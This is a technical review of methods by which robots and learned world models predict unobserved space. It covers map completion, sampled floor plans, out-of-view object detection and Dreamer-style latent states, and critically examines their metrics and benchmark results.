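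View extrapolation predicts what two extra depth cameras, turned 45° to the left and right, would see, and projects those images onto the floor plan. Its maps scored slightly better than the visible-area maps, but the robot reached its target less than half as often with them. The projected maps were speckled, and false obstacles probably blocked the planner's routes. Evidently, a bad completion can be much worse for navigation than none, even when average map accuracy is slightly higher.

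Occupancy Anticipation also won the 2020 Habitat challenge, where the robot had noisy sensors and no position sensor. It succeeded in only 27.5% of trials, and its SPL was 20.9%, compared with 14.6% for the runner-up. A rival method that learned to navigate without an explicit map scored zero on one of the challenge's two test sets, although it had reached an SPL of 96% with perfect position data after 2.5 billion frames of experience.

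The network's typical mistake was to predict that narrow corridors were blocked. In one trial, the map showed the corridor to the next room as occupied, so the robot stayed in one part of the house and did not make the observation that would have corrected the map. In other views, the network predicted entrances to rooms that did not exist. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the network cannot handle views with more than one possible solution.

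### Learning layouts or learning obstacles

*ProxMaP* (Sharma, Chen and Tokekar, 2022) objects more generally that a network required to predict the map all around the robot overfits by learning the room layouts in its training data. This is plausible because, although the front of a sofa is evidence about where its back is, the view ahead may contain no evidence about the room behind the robot. A network can reduce its training loss on map cells there by recognising the room and reproducing its memorised layout. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained on 72 scanned buildings, so their network had few layouts to memorise.

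ProxMaP therefore predicts only the robot's immediate surroundings. To create a training example, the robot makes one map from its present position and two more from positions 0.3 m to the left and right, with the camera turned by 30°. The network learns to predict the combination of all three maps from the first, labeling each cell free, occupied or unknown. This requires no prior scan of the building. The hidden cells are mostly continuations of obstacles that the robot can partly see.

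Sharma and colleagues trained their network on 20 simulated living rooms and tested it on others, where its accuracy was 92.4%. Accuracy fell to 87.5% on maps from scans of real buildings. This modest drop does not establish the claim about overfitting, because they trained no all-round version of the network for comparison. They cite Occupancy Anticipation as an example, although the square it predicts lies in front of the camera. Another of their results suggests that the size of the predicted area is not the only factor. The share of "occupied" predictions that were right fell from 88% to 84% for the main version, but from 60% to 44% for a variant with the same inputs and nearby target that predicted probabilities by minimising squared error. *Enhanced Robot Planning and Perception Through Environment Prediction* (Sharma, 2024) repeats the overfitting claim in the same words, without a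 new test.

ProxMaP's planner favors sensed cells over predicted ones when choosing a path, and it sets the robot's speed in proportion to its confidence that the path is free. In 102 simulated trials, a score combining success and travel time rose from 0.589 to 0.662 with prediction. In a larger, more cluttered room, the relative gain shrank from 12% to 9%, and wrong predictions often kept the robot from taking a shorter route.

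### Two passages, one open

All these systems plan with one map that holds separate values for each cell. Suppose a wall with two passages, A and B, stands between a robot and its goal. Exactly one is open, and nothing in view indicates which. The correct probability of being open is 0.5 for each passage, and a well-trained network can output exactly these numbers.

A planner must combine the probabilities of individual cells to find the chance that the robot can get through. If it treats the cells as independent, it gets the values in the right-hand column.

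| Layout | True probability | From independent cells |
|---|---|---|
| Only A open | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Only B open | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Both open | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both closed | 0 | 0.25 |

The calculated chance that at least one passage is open is 1 − 0.25 = 75%, but the true chance is 100%. Half of the probability falls on layouts that cannot occur. Converting the map to filled or free cells doesn't help, because with both passages at 0.5, any single threshold either closes both or opens both.

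Such an error can change the robot's route. Say each passage is 6 m from the robot and 4 m from the goal, and the passages are 4 m apart. A known detour takes 15 m. If the robot tries A first, it travels 10 m when A is open and 14 m when it has to go on to B, so the expected distance is 12 m. With independent cells there is also a 25% chance of finding both closed, returning to the start and taking the detour, 31 m in all. The expected distance becomes

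0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 14 + 0.25 × 31 = 16.25 m,

and the robot takes the detour.

Scoring the cells one at a time cannot detect the problem, because each 0.5 is calibrated and gets the best possible expected Brier score and log loss. Detecting it requires scoring the whole layout. The independent model gives the true layout a probability of 0.25, a log loss of 2 bits, while a model that has learned that exactly one passage is open gives it 0.5, a loss of 1 bit.

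Sampling whole maps preserves the dependency. Out of ten sampled maps, about five would have only A open, about five would have only B open, and none would have both closed. The planner can then count the maps that contain a route. The model must sample each map as a unit, because drawing every cell separately from its own probability would bring back the 75%.

### Sampling maps with a diffusion model

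*Generative-Model Predictive Planning for Navigation in Partially Observable Environments* (Quilter, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws such samples with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible map remains. Different starting noise gives different maps. The simulated agent has no camera and receives only its direction and its position relative to the goal. It detects obstacles by running into them.

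The method, called BeliefDiffusion, repeats the following steps as the agent moves:

1. Given the history of the agent's moves and collisions, the model draws ten maps of the surrounding 8 × 8 cells.
2. A path planner finds a route to the goal in each map.
3. The software merges the ten maps by a vote. A cell counts as blocked if at least a set share of the maps show it as blocked.
4. The software checks all ten routes against the merged map, rejects those that run through blocked cells and picks the best of the rest.

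Quilter and colleagues collected training data from 100 synthetic maps and tested BeliefDiffusion in 2,000 trials on 100 new ones. The agent reached its goal in 47.3% of trials. The best agent trained directly by reinforcement learning, which used a network with memory, reached its goal in 45.5%. If the trials were independent, chance could easily produce a gap that small. The saving in data is more convincing, since BeliefDiffusion reached 45.8% with one million steps of experience, while the reinforcement learning agent needed 500 million to reach 45.5%.

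Two other comparisons are more relevant to the two-passage problem. Quilter and colleagues trained a network of the same type to predict one map by minimising squared error, which pushes every cell towards its average over the possible layouts. The predicted maps showed no recognisable paths, and the agent using them succeeded in 20.4% of trials. With a single diffusion sample, the success rate was 33.0%. One coherent guess was apparently more useful than an average of many, although the agent had no way to check whether the guess was right. Five samples raised the rate to 45.5%, and going from ten to fifteen did not improve it further.

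The vote in step 3 loses some of the information that sampling preserved. If five maps show A closed and the other five show B closed, the merged map either blocks both passages or opens both, depending on the required share. Each of the ten routes still comes from a coherent map, but the software evaluates it against a merged layout that may not match any of the ten maps.

The samples sometimes contradict observations. In a test with larger maps, 97.1% of the cells the agent had crossed were empty in the samples, and 95.9% of the obstacles it had hit appeared as walls. The remaining few percent are hallucinations in the strict sense, because the agent had already observed those cells.

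### Sampling maps from written rules

This mistake cannot occur in MAPLE, Aladum and Ahmed's exploration method from the previous section, because each of its 16 maps copies the observed cells exactly and fills in only the unknown ones. MAPLE's hand-written prior is a modified Mondrian process, a random procedure that cuts a rectangle into smaller rectangles.

In the original process, a rectangle of width w and height h starts with a budget λ. The procedure draws a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1/(w + h). If the number exceeds the budget, the rectangle stays whole. Otherwise the procedure subtracts the number from the budget, makes a vertical cut with probability w/(w + h) or a horizontal cut with probability h/(w + h) at a random position, and repeats the process in both parts with the remaining budget. The chance that a rectangle stays whole is e^(−λ(w + h)).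 With λ = 0.05, that is 22% for a 20 × 10 m hall and 61% for a 5 × 5 m room, so large spaces tend to get more walls.

Aladum and Ahmed adapt the cuts to what the robot has seen. Their program first extends observed walls and open floor by random lengths, and it gives priority to cuts that line up with these walls. It stops cutting a rectangle when both sides are shorter than twice the typical room width nearby. If part of the predicted floor is sealed off, the program opens a doorway in a predicted wall.

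MAPLE values a frontier by counting the unknown cells the robot would see from there in each of its 16 maps, then averaging the counts. MapEx, a method that uses trained networks, averages its predicted maps first, works out what would be visible in the average map, and adds up the variance of the predictions there. Aladum and Ahmed tried both calculations with both kinds of map. On floor plans with a sensor range of 5 m, the map-by-map calculation cut the travel needed to see 90% of the space by 49.9% with MAPLE's maps and by 47.9% with MapEx's. The advantage shrank at longer sensor ranges. In most conditions, the choice of calculation mattered more than whether the maps came from trained networks or written rules. The two calculations also measure different things, unknown cells and variance, so not all of the gain comes from keeping the maps separate.

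A further test makes it doubtful that the benefit came from accurate walls. When Aladum and Ahmed removed the adaptation to observed geometry, the predicted walls no longer overlapped with the real ones (an IoU of 0, compared with 0.15 to 0.19 for the full method), but exploration got no worse overall. On the floor plans at 5 m, the full method travelled 9.5% farther than the version with misplaced walls. Expecting walls of roughly the right number and size may be enough for choosing a frontier, but a robot planning a route to a fixed goal, as in the two-passage example, needs to know where the walls are.

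### How each prior fails in an unusual building

MAPLE draws only horizontal and vertical walls, so in a museum with a round central hall and curved corridors, it would extend a corridor in a straight line and divide the rest into rectangles. All 16 maps would share this error. Their agreement would look like confidence, but it would come from the rules rather than from evidence about the museum. Anyone who reads those rules can at least foresee this weakness.

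A trained network has no such list of assumptions. It might continue the curve for a short distance, because nearby cells support it, and then fall back on room shapes that were common in training. It could also fail in a building full of right angles if the corridors were narrower than those in its training data, and nobody could tell this from the network's design. But engineers can retrain a network on round buildings, and it can learn regularities that nobody thought to write down, such as free floor behind a chair, while MAPLE would need new rules for either.

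On new floor plans from the collection that supplied MapEx's training data, MapEx's trained networks had a lower Brier score than MAPLE (0.069 against 0.078 at 5 m). MAPLE had the lower score on maps that robots had made of real buildings (0.156 against 0.165), but MapEx still had the lower log loss there. One likely reason is that MAPLE assigns zero probability of occupancy to any cell that is free in all 16 of its maps. The evaluation raised this probability to one in a billion, which still gives a log loss of 20.7 for each such cell that turns out to be occupied.

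Two of those real buildings are clearly different in shape from MAPLE's rectangles. In one, MAPLE's robot travelled 12% to 32% less than a robot that always went to the nearest frontier. In the other, it travelled farther than that robot at 5 and 10 m, as noted in the previous section, but 26% less at 20 m. Wrongly predicted walls can only make MAPLE's robot travel farther. The museum would be more dangerous for a robot that set its speed by predicted free space, as ProxMaP's planner does, because the robot could reach a wall before a sensor reading corrected the map.

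## Predicting objects that are out of sight

A robot searching for a chair needs to estimate where chairs are likely to be, including places behind a table or outside the camera's view. In *Believing is Seeing* (2024), Bhattacharjee, Campbell and Shome call this task unobserved object detection. Given one colour image, a model predicts a separate distribution over locations for each type of object, on a grid that extends behind the visible surfaces and beyond the edges of the image. For a picture of a dining table, the distribution for "chair" might have one peak behind the table and another just outside the frame.

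Each distribution sums to one over the whole grid, so it describes where a chair would be if there were one but doesn't give the probability that there is one. A refrigerator that is certainly in the room and one that is very unlikely to be there could produce the same distribution. The grid also includes the visible part of the room, and it has no label to show which peaks come from pixels and which the model inferred.

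### Getting locations out of existing models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained no new model. Their 3D pipeline uses Diffusion with Forward Models (DFM), a diffusion model that turns one image into a full 3D scene:

1. DFM generates a scene that fits the image, and the software renders it from the original camera position and three others around the room.
2. An ordinary object detector, YOLOv8x, marks the chairs in these views and attaches a confidence to each.
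3. The software projects the marked boxes back into 3D.
4. After 25 samples for each extra camera position, it averages the confidences in each voxel and normalises the result so that it sums to one.

The average in step 4 leaves out points with zero confidence. A voxel where a chair appears in one sample can therefore score as high as a voxel where it appears in all 25, so the score does not measure how often a chair appears there, even though the samples could have provided that frequency.

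A pipeline that needs fewer resources uses SDXL, an image generator, to widen the picture by 140 pixels on each side. It repeats this 200 times with different settings and instructions, then runs the same detector on the widened pictures. This can predict a chair beyond the frame but not one hidden behind the table.

The researchers also tested vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text. They added a black strip to each side of the picture and repeatedly asked the models whether a given object was "likely" to be in the left strip, the right strip or the original frame. The models could answer only yes or no, and each region's score was the fraction of yes answers. But a model that puts the chance of a chair at 70% should answer yes every time, because 70% is likely, so its score would be 1 rather than 0.7.

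### One real scene to score against

A picture of a dining table could have come from many different rooms. The real room may have all its chairs on the right, but a room with a chair on the left could have produced the same picture. A good model should predict that a chair could be in either place, but the researchers can check that prediction against only the real room.

Take an invented example with eight positions in a row. The picture implies that the chair is at position 3 or position 6 with equal probability, and in this room it is at 3. A measure that penalised every wrong position would mark down a correct forecast for the probability it puts on 6. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore use asymmetric measures, which start from the places where the real room has the object and check the prediction there. The main one is normalised cross-entropy,

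H× = −Σ G(x) log D(x) / log n,

where G is the distribution from the real room, D is the model's distribution and n is the number of cells. Dividing by log n gives a uniform distribution a score of 1, and lower is better. The nearest-peak distance is the average distance from each real peak to the closest predicted one, as a share of the grid's diagonal. The false negative rate is the share of objects for which the prediction has no peak, meaning no cell above 1.4 times the uniform value. For this rate, the peak can be anywhere in the grid.

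| Forecast (the chair is at 3) | Cross-entropy | Nearest-peak distance | Counts as a miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 at position 3, 0.5 at position 6 | 0.33 | 0 | No |
| 1 at position 3 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 at position 6 | Infinite | 43% | No |
| 0.25 each at 1, 3, 5 and 7 | 0.67 | 0 | No |
| 0.125 at every position | 1 | Infinite | Yes |

The forecast that puts all its probability on position 3 beats the correct one on cross-entropy only because the chair happens to be there. In half of all such rooms the chair is at 6, and the same forecast then gets an infinite penalty, while the correct forecast scores 0.33 every time. Cross-entropy is the log loss from the first section applied to locations, so it favours correct probabilities when averaged over enough rooms.

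The other two measures lack this safeguard. The forecast with four peaks puts three quarters of its probability in the wrong places and still gets a perfect distance score and no miss. Even the bet on position 6 does not count as a miss. Cross-entropy penalises invented chairs only indirectly, through the probability they take from position 3.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues paired each scene only with objects it contains, so no model was tested on, for example, whether it would predict a refrigerator in a room without one. A program that predicted every object in every room could therefore have a false negative rate of zero. Region accuracy, another of the measures, does penalise false alarms, but coarsely. It divides the widened picture into left, centre and right and checks whether the prediction and the real picture agree on the object's presence in each.

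*SR-JEPA* (2026) describes a test for the reverse task, in which the model receives a location and infers the object. Before the model processes a 3D scan, the researchers delete an object and put a small sphere of 32 points at its centre. The sphere is the same for every object, so its shape doesn't reveal what was deleted. The deleted object serves as the correct answer for scoring, although other answers may be equally plausible, such as a lamp instead of a table beside a sofa. The sphere also indicates that an object is present, which is information a robot at a doorway doesn't have.

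### Worse than uniform on the probabilities

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested ten indoor scenes from each of two collections, RealEstate10k and NYU Depth V2, with one input image per scene. The uniform baseline spreads its probability evenly over the grid, and the oracle uses the real distribution. These are the results for the widened picture on RealEstate10k:

| Method | Cross-entropy | Nearest-peak distance | False negative rate | Region accuracy |
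|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.000 | Infinite | 1.000 | 0.553 |
| Oracle | 0.690 | 0% | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| DFM | 1.555 | 6.0% | 0.032 | 0.747 |
| SDXL, object named in the prompt | 1.257 | 0.4% | 0.000 | 0.918 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1.332 | 25.4% | 0.024 | 0.816 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.880 | 22.1% | 0.076 | 0.772 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 1.968 | 24.4% | 0.124 | 0.733 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34b | 1.232 | 25.3% | 0.262 | 0.770 |

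Every model has a worse cross-entropy than the uniform baseline in this and all the other indoor tests, including the 3D ones. SDXL's score of 1.257 means that, on a geometric average, it gave the real locations about one twenty-fourth of the probability a uniform forecast would have. The paper nevertheless highlights SDXL's 1.223 on NYU Depth V2 as the best result apart from the oracle's. The scores also vary widely between cases, so a few very confident mistakes may account for much of the average.

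The uniform baseline scores very poorly on the distance and false negative measures because a flat distribution never reaches the threshold of 1.4 times its own value, so it has no peaks. Its region accuracy is 0.553 because it predicts no object in any region, which is correct wherever the object is absent. All the models score higher on region accuracy, so they carry some information about where objects are.

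DFM's results in full 3D on RealEstate10k suggest that its probabilities go wrong because their peaks are misplaced. Its distributions were about as concentrated as the real ones, with a normalised entropy of 0.303 against 0.288, but its cross-entropy was 2.471. Its nearest peak was on average 9.2% of the grid's diagonal away, or about three voxels. A robot could use such a peak as a hint about where to look, but the probability it gives for a particular voxel is badly overconfident.

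A simpler explanation for SDXL's lead is that its instructions named the object, as in "extend this scene naturally on both sides, with objects like" a refrigerator, and the test included only objects that were there. Without the object's name, the false negative rate over both collections rose from 0 to 49% and region accuracy fell from 0.928 to 0.716, which is lower than ChatGPT-4o's. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that naming the object probably biases the distribution. I would go further, because most of SDXL's advantage seems to come from instructions that gave away part of the answer.

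DFM needs no such hint, and it can place objects behind other objects. In one kitchen, it assigned some probability to a sink hidden behind the refrigerator. Of its failures, 57% were wrong predictions about objects that nothing blocked, and the other 43% were the detector's misses in ambiguous scenes, such as a corridor with several doors. DFM is also slow. Each sample took about 25 minutes per camera position, which came to 48 days of computing for each collection. Reducing the number of samples from 25 to 10 saved time but raised the false negative rate in the widened picture from 4% to 72%.

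All these numbers come from a very small test. For the widened picture, RealEstate10k supplied 31 scene-object pairs and NYU Depth V2 supplied 19, so DFM's false negative rate of 0.032 is a single miss. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the vision-language models' training data may have included the test images. The table is therefore poor evidence about current systems. A later section covers newer tests.

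Evidence about unfamiliar places is limited. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that DFM generalises poorly to NYU Depth V2, where its 3D distributions were often nearly flat. For a car in an outdoor scene, the output was almost exactly uniform. A flat distribution is a useful warning because a planner can detect that it contains no information. The warning is not dependable, though, because the entropy in the widened picture was lower on NYU Depth V2 than on RealEstate10k (0.696 against 0.774).

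### Planning a route through an unseen room

*MatterDoor* (Bhattacharjee, Lu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) uses a similar prediction to plan routes. A simulated robot stands outside a doorway, receives one partial view of the room and has to plan a route to a target, such as a shelf, that it may not see. The plan must account for hidden obstacles as well as the target's location.

The method again uses pretrained models without further training. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, first estimates what kind of room lies behind the door and combines this with a table of which objects are plausible in which rooms:

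score = Σ P(room type | view) × plausibility of the object in that room type.

If the score is at least 0.40, an image generator widens the view up to 100 times, using a prompt that names the object. Other models label the objects in each picture and estimate depth to turn the picture into a 3D point cloud. Each sample takes about one second, compared with 25 minutes for DFM.

The planner treats each point cloud as a possible room and computes

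estimated success = rooms in which the route hits nothing and ends at the object / all sampled rooms.

The planner checks the whole route and the object's location within the same sampled room, without merging the samples into one map. As with the sampled floor plans in the previous section, this preserves the dependencies between cells. The software copies the observed geometry into every sample, so the rooms differ only in their unseen parts. Each point has a position and an object label, but no record of whether a camera observed it.

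For a route fixed in advance, a standard bound on sampling error says that the chance of an estimate from N samples being off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). With 100 samples, the chance of an error of 15 percentage points or more is at most 2.2%. The bound is looser for a route that the planner has picked as the best of many. It also applies only to estimates of the probability under the generator. If the generator furnishes rooms differently from real homes, more samples won't correct the resulting error.

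The threshold of 0.40 introduces an error of this kind. Suppose the view is equally compatible with a kitchen and an office, and a microwave has a plausibility of 0.9 in kitchens and 0 in offices. The score is 0.45, so the request passes and the generator receives an instruction to include a microwave. The sampled rooms no longer reflect the doubt about whether there is one. In the benchmark, 856 of the 1,000 requests were for objects that were not in the room, and 291 of these passed. Nearly all of those objects were at least plausible for the type of room.

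### Finding the object and reaching it

The benchmark consists of 100 doorway views from scans of real buildings, each paired with ten types of object. For the 184 objects that were present, Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured whether a generated object came within 1 m of the real one. At least one of the 100 samples did so for 92.5% of the objects, compared with 3.9% for 100 random placements.

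Like the measures above, this hit rate does not penalize marking too many locations. A control that marked the object everywhere in the room scored 100%, and the researchers left it out of their main table because it gives no usable location. The hit rate for a single sample is also uncertain. The main table reports 90.1%, but an analysis of the number of samples gives 54.4%, and the two figures should nearly agree.

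A better measure in the same study is the energy score:

energy = average distance from the samples to the real object − half the average distance between samples.

The second term rewards spreading the samples when the location is uncertain. In the example with eight positions, samples split evenly between 3 and 6 score 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75 whether the chair is at 3 or 6. Always choosing 3 scores 0 or 3, an average of 1.5, and spreading the samples over 1, 3, 5 and 7 averages 1.0. Lower scores are better, so the correct forecast ranks first, and adding positions with no basis makes the score worse. The generated objects score 2.26 m, compared with 3.42 m for random placement, a much smaller margin than the hit rates suggest. The calculation leaves out samples in which the object did not appear.

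For the planning test, the researchers replayed the chosen routes in the scans of the real rooms, in 173 tasks:

| Rooms used for planning | Ends within 1 m of the object | Collides | Ends there without colliding | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible scene and one random target | 6.9% | 81.5% | 1.7% | 5.05 m |
| One generated room | 4.0% | 97.1% | 1.7% | 6.03 m |
| 100 generated rooms | 23.1% | 42.8% | 9.8% | 2.69 m |
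| The real room | 100% | 7.5% | 92.5% | 1.10 m |

Planning with 100 generated rooms helped even with the 90 objects entirely outside the doorway view. The robot reached 17.8% of them, compared with 1.1% for a random target. Planning with a single generated room was worse than planning with none, because the planner treated all the free space in that room as certain, and the route nearly always ran into something in the real room.

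Still, fewer than one route in ten reached the object without a collision. The robot did not use its sensors after leaving the doorway, so a real robot should collide far less often. The random baseline used one target and no hidden obstacles and took 1.6 seconds to plan, while the full method used 100 hypotheses and took about 79 seconds. A baseline with 100 random targets would have shown how much of the gain came from the generator's knowledge of rooms. The study also does not test whether the estimated success of a route matches how often such routes succeed.

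### Updating the guess after a look

Neither study's method updates its distribution when the robot sees more. *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning* (2026) describes a method that does, by keeping an explicit belief about where each hidden object is. A language model writes three sentences about each object's common uses, and a second model converts the sentences into vectors whose similarity ranges from −1 to 1.

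When the robot finds one object, this similarity determines how it updates its estimate of where another object is. A similarity of 1 means the other object must be in the same place, 0 means the discovery gives no information about its location, and −1 means it must be somewhere else. Values in between blend these cases. For example, suppose the saucers are equally likely to be in any of four cupboards, and cups and saucers have a similarity of 0.6. If the robot finds a cup in one cupboard, a linear blend gives the saucers a probability of 0.7 of being there and 0.1 of being in each of the others.

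An engineer can inspect every step of this update, which is impossible with an image generator. The weak point is the 0.6, because it measures how similar two descriptions are, and nobody has counted how often the objects share a cupboard. A hammer and a nail gun have similar uses, but the hammer may be in a kitchen drawer and the nail gun in the garage.

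## Dreamer and other latent models: the unseen held in a hidden state

With the maps and scenes in the previous sections, a program can look up a particular place, such as the cell behind the table, and read a number there, even if that number is a poor estimate. Many world models have no such map. They compress what the agent has seen into a list of numbers and predict how those numbers will change. This list is called a latent state because no sensor measures it directly.

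*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) presented PlaNet, an agent that plans in such a latent state. The Dreamer agents grew out of PlaNet. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third generation, DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with one configuration and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. A later section covers how its successor, Dreamer 4, performs outside its training data.

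### The recurrent state-space model

PlaNet and the first three generations of Dreamer share a design called the recurrent state-space model. Its state has two parts. A recurrent network updates the memory, h, by a fixed calculation, while the model draws the stochastic state, z, at random from a distribution. With a for the action and o for the observation, each step uses

memory: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

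prior: p(z_t | h_t)

posterior: q(z_t | h_t, o_t).

The prior predicts z before the new image arrives, and the posterior is an estimate of z that also uses the image. They correspond to the prediction and correction steps in the first section, but here networks learn both. Samples from the posterior go back into the memory while the agent acts, but samples from the prior replace them while it imagines, because there are no images then. DreamerV3's policy, the network that chooses actions, learns entirely from imagined sequences.

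In PlaNet's tests, Hafner and colleagues found that good planning needed both the deterministic and the random part of the state. A model with only a deterministic memory predicts a single future, and a planner can easily exploit its errors, while information is hard to carry across several steps if the model uses only random draws. PlaNet drew z from bell curves. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), DreamerV2 replaced these with categorical variables, which each take one of a fixed set of values.

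### A ball behind a screen

Suppose a ball rolls from left to right towards a screen, and z is a single variable with three values: "left" (the ball is in view to the left of the screen), "hidden" and "right".

1. The ball is in view. The posterior puts nearly all its probability on "left". Over several images, the memory picks up the ball's speed.
2. The ball passes behind the screen. The image now looks exactly like one of a scene without a ball, so only the memory can tell the model that there is one.
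3. The ball is due to come out. In training it came out on time in 80% of cases and got stuck behind the screen in the rest. The prior is 0.8 for "right" and 0.2 for "hidden".
4. The next image arrives. If it shows the ball, the posterior moves to "right". If it shows only the screen, the posterior moves to "hidden", and the memory now includes the fact that the ball is late.

If the agent imagines step 4 without an image, the ball comes out in about 80 of 100 rollouts (imagined sequences). Each rollout contains a ball in one definite place. The probability of 0.8 is in the prior, or in the count over many rollouts, so a planner can't get it from a single rollout. PlaNet's planner sampled one rollout for each candidate sequence of actions. Hafner and colleagues found this sufficient because the planner compares a large number of sequences.

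In one of PlaNet's test tasks, a cart has to swing up a pole and can roll out of the fixed camera's view. Hafner and colleagues give DreamerV3 five images from a maze and have it predict the next 45 from the actions alone. The predicted frames keep the maze's general structure, but a few examples don't establish how often the model correctly predicts a corridor it has not seen.

### What the training loss rewards

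The loss uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) ln(q(z) / p(z)).

It is zero when the two distributions are the same. If the posterior is certain, it equals −ln of the probability that the prior gave to the actual outcome. For the ball, that is 0.22 nats if it comes out and 1.61 nats if it doesn't. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) DreamerV3 minimises

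loss = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(image) − ln p(reward) − ln p(episode continues)

L_dyn = max(1, KL(q ‖ p)), with q held fixed

L_rep = max(1, KL(q ‖ p)), with p held fixed.

L_pred trains the model to reconstruct the current image from its state and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. L_dyn moves the prior towards the posterior, so the forecasts improve. L_rep moves the posterior towards the prior, which makes the states easier to forecast.

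Without the floor of 1 nat, L_dyn would be the log loss from the first section, and the prior would learn the correct 0.8. The floor is meant to stop the model from making its states trivially predictable and nearly empty, but in the ball example it also gives vaguer forecasts a lower loss than the correct one. Any forecast between 0.37 and 0.63 has a log loss at or below 1 nat for both outcomes, which the floor raises to 1, so its average loss is 1. The correct forecast has an average loss of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 1.12, so the rule is no longer strictly proper. A real state has many variables, and the effect disappears when the other variables contribute at least 1 nat by themselves.

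The encoder can lower L_rep by dropping details that are hard to predict. L_pred counteracts this for visible objects, because the model must reconstruct them. A hidden ball has no pixels to reconstruct, so remembering it helps only if the ball affects a later image or reward in the same training sequence. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses robot models that build on DreamerV3 and were trained on sequences of 64 steps. These models get little training signal to remember a cup that stays out of sight for longer than that.

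Some latent models don't redraw images, so no reconstruction loss pushes them to keep even visible things in the hidden state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) cites work by Toso and co-workers on encoders that learn only by predicting the next latent state. Such an encoder can reach the minimum loss while discarding every unstable motion of the system or keeping only features that are irrelevant for control.

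### A belief with no places in it

Hafner and colleagues describe the output of PlaNet's encoder as an "approximate belief" over the hidden state, and Zidan and colleagues use the term "belief-like". Both descriptions are fair because the posterior is a distribution that depends on all past observations and actions through h, and the model updates it at every step.

The memory itself, however, is a single vector without probabilities. DreamerV3 also draws its categorical variables independently once h is fixed, which could bring back the two-passage problem from the section on floor plans. If one variable represents passage A and another represents passage B, half of the sampled states will have both open or both closed. A single variable with the values "only A" and "only B" avoids this. L_rep makes states more predictable partly so that independent draws are good enough.

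The larger gap is that the latent state doesn't record where its information came from. No entry of h or z stands for the floor behind the screen, so nothing can mark that floor as observed or inferred. The decoder can draw a room the agent has never entered in the same style as a room the agent is looking at. In the ball example, "left" comes from pixels and "hidden" from memory, yet they are two values of the same variable. A latent state has no equivalent of OctoMap's missing node, which records that no beam has reached a cell, so any warning has to come from an additional calculation.

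### Surprise: a warning after the look

The divergence between posterior and prior is already such a calculation. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2026), use it to find faulty sensors. In DreamerV3 agents, they found that this surprise grew with the amount of noise they added to the sensor data. Their agent therefore looks for the set of sensors with the lowest surprise,

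choose the sensors that minimise KL(q(z | h, their readings) ‖ p(z | h)),

and ignores the rest. During training they switch off sensors at random, so that a missing sensor doesn't itself cause surprise.

They tested this in the driving simulator CARLA and the robot benchmark Safety Gymnasium, adding noise such as glare, jitter and occlusion but always leaving at least one sensor intact. They report that their agent was the most robust overall and kept earning high rewards in CARLA when up to five sensors failed.

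An agent with only one sensor can't switch to another, so it compares each image with the model's reconstruction of it. It rejects the image if the error is more than five standard deviations above normal and denoising doesn't help. The agent then runs on the prior alone, treating the whole scene as unseen, until it accepts an image again. The same idea helped Cosmos, a video generator, when most of its input was corrupted. An average quality score rose from 0.755 to 0.810, but the score measures visual quality, consistency and smoothness, not whether the generated events are correct.

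Choosing the least surprising sensors can mean rejecting a working sensor because it detects something unexpected. Suppose the ball is stuck, a working camera shows only the screen, and a broken one replays an old picture of the ball coming out. The working camera causes 1.61 nats of surprise and the broken one 0.22, so the rule chooses the broken camera. It could also reject a working camera that shows a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. The experiments corrupt the sensors, so they don't test how the rule handles an intact sensor that detects an unexpected event.

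Surprise also doesn't show that the forecast was bad. The stuck ball produces 1.61 nats of surprise even though the model's 20% was exactly right. Computing surprise requires the new image, so the agent can't use it as a warning about what is behind the screen before looking. It also can't be computed in imagined rollouts, which have no images.

### Disagreement: a warning before the look

An ensemble can give a warning earlier, because its members can disagree about a prediction that nobody has checked yet. Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (2026), train five small networks alongside DreamerV3. Each one takes the present state and action and predicts the encoder's output for the next image. The uncertainty is the variance of the K predictions around their mean:

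u = Σ ‖prediction_k − mean‖² / (K − 1).

The "knowledge boundary" is the limit of the region in which the model's predictions are reliable. The method uses u to find it in two ways. First, u adds to the agent's reward, so the agent explores situations that the networks cannot yet predict. Second, u filters the imagined rollouts that train the policy. A step counts as risky if its u is more than two standard deviations above the running average for that depth of the rollout. The method discards any rollout in which at least 25% of the steps are risky, or at least four steps in a 16-step rollout.

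When the ball is behind the screen, u does not reflect the uncertainty about whether it will come out. The networks minimise squared error, so each learns the average of the two outcomes. After enough examples they all predict the same average, and u is close to zero. This is intended, because otherwise the agent would keep exploring things that are merely random. To predict whether the ball will come out, the agent has to use the prior's 0.8.

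After 100,000 training steps in CARLA, Liu and colleagues' agent drove an average of 502 m and earned a reward of 476, compared with 391 m and 375 for plain DreamerV3. Exploration and filtering each helped when used alone. The agent's crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 compared with 2,449, but if this measure accumulates with distance, the two agents are about equal per metre, at 6.1 and 6.3. The average score on six robot control tasks rose from 456.5 to 607.9, and the agent did best of those tested on four of five Atari games. Liu and colleagues chose these tasks and games because DreamerV3 had done poorly on them, so the average gain elsewhere is probably smaller.

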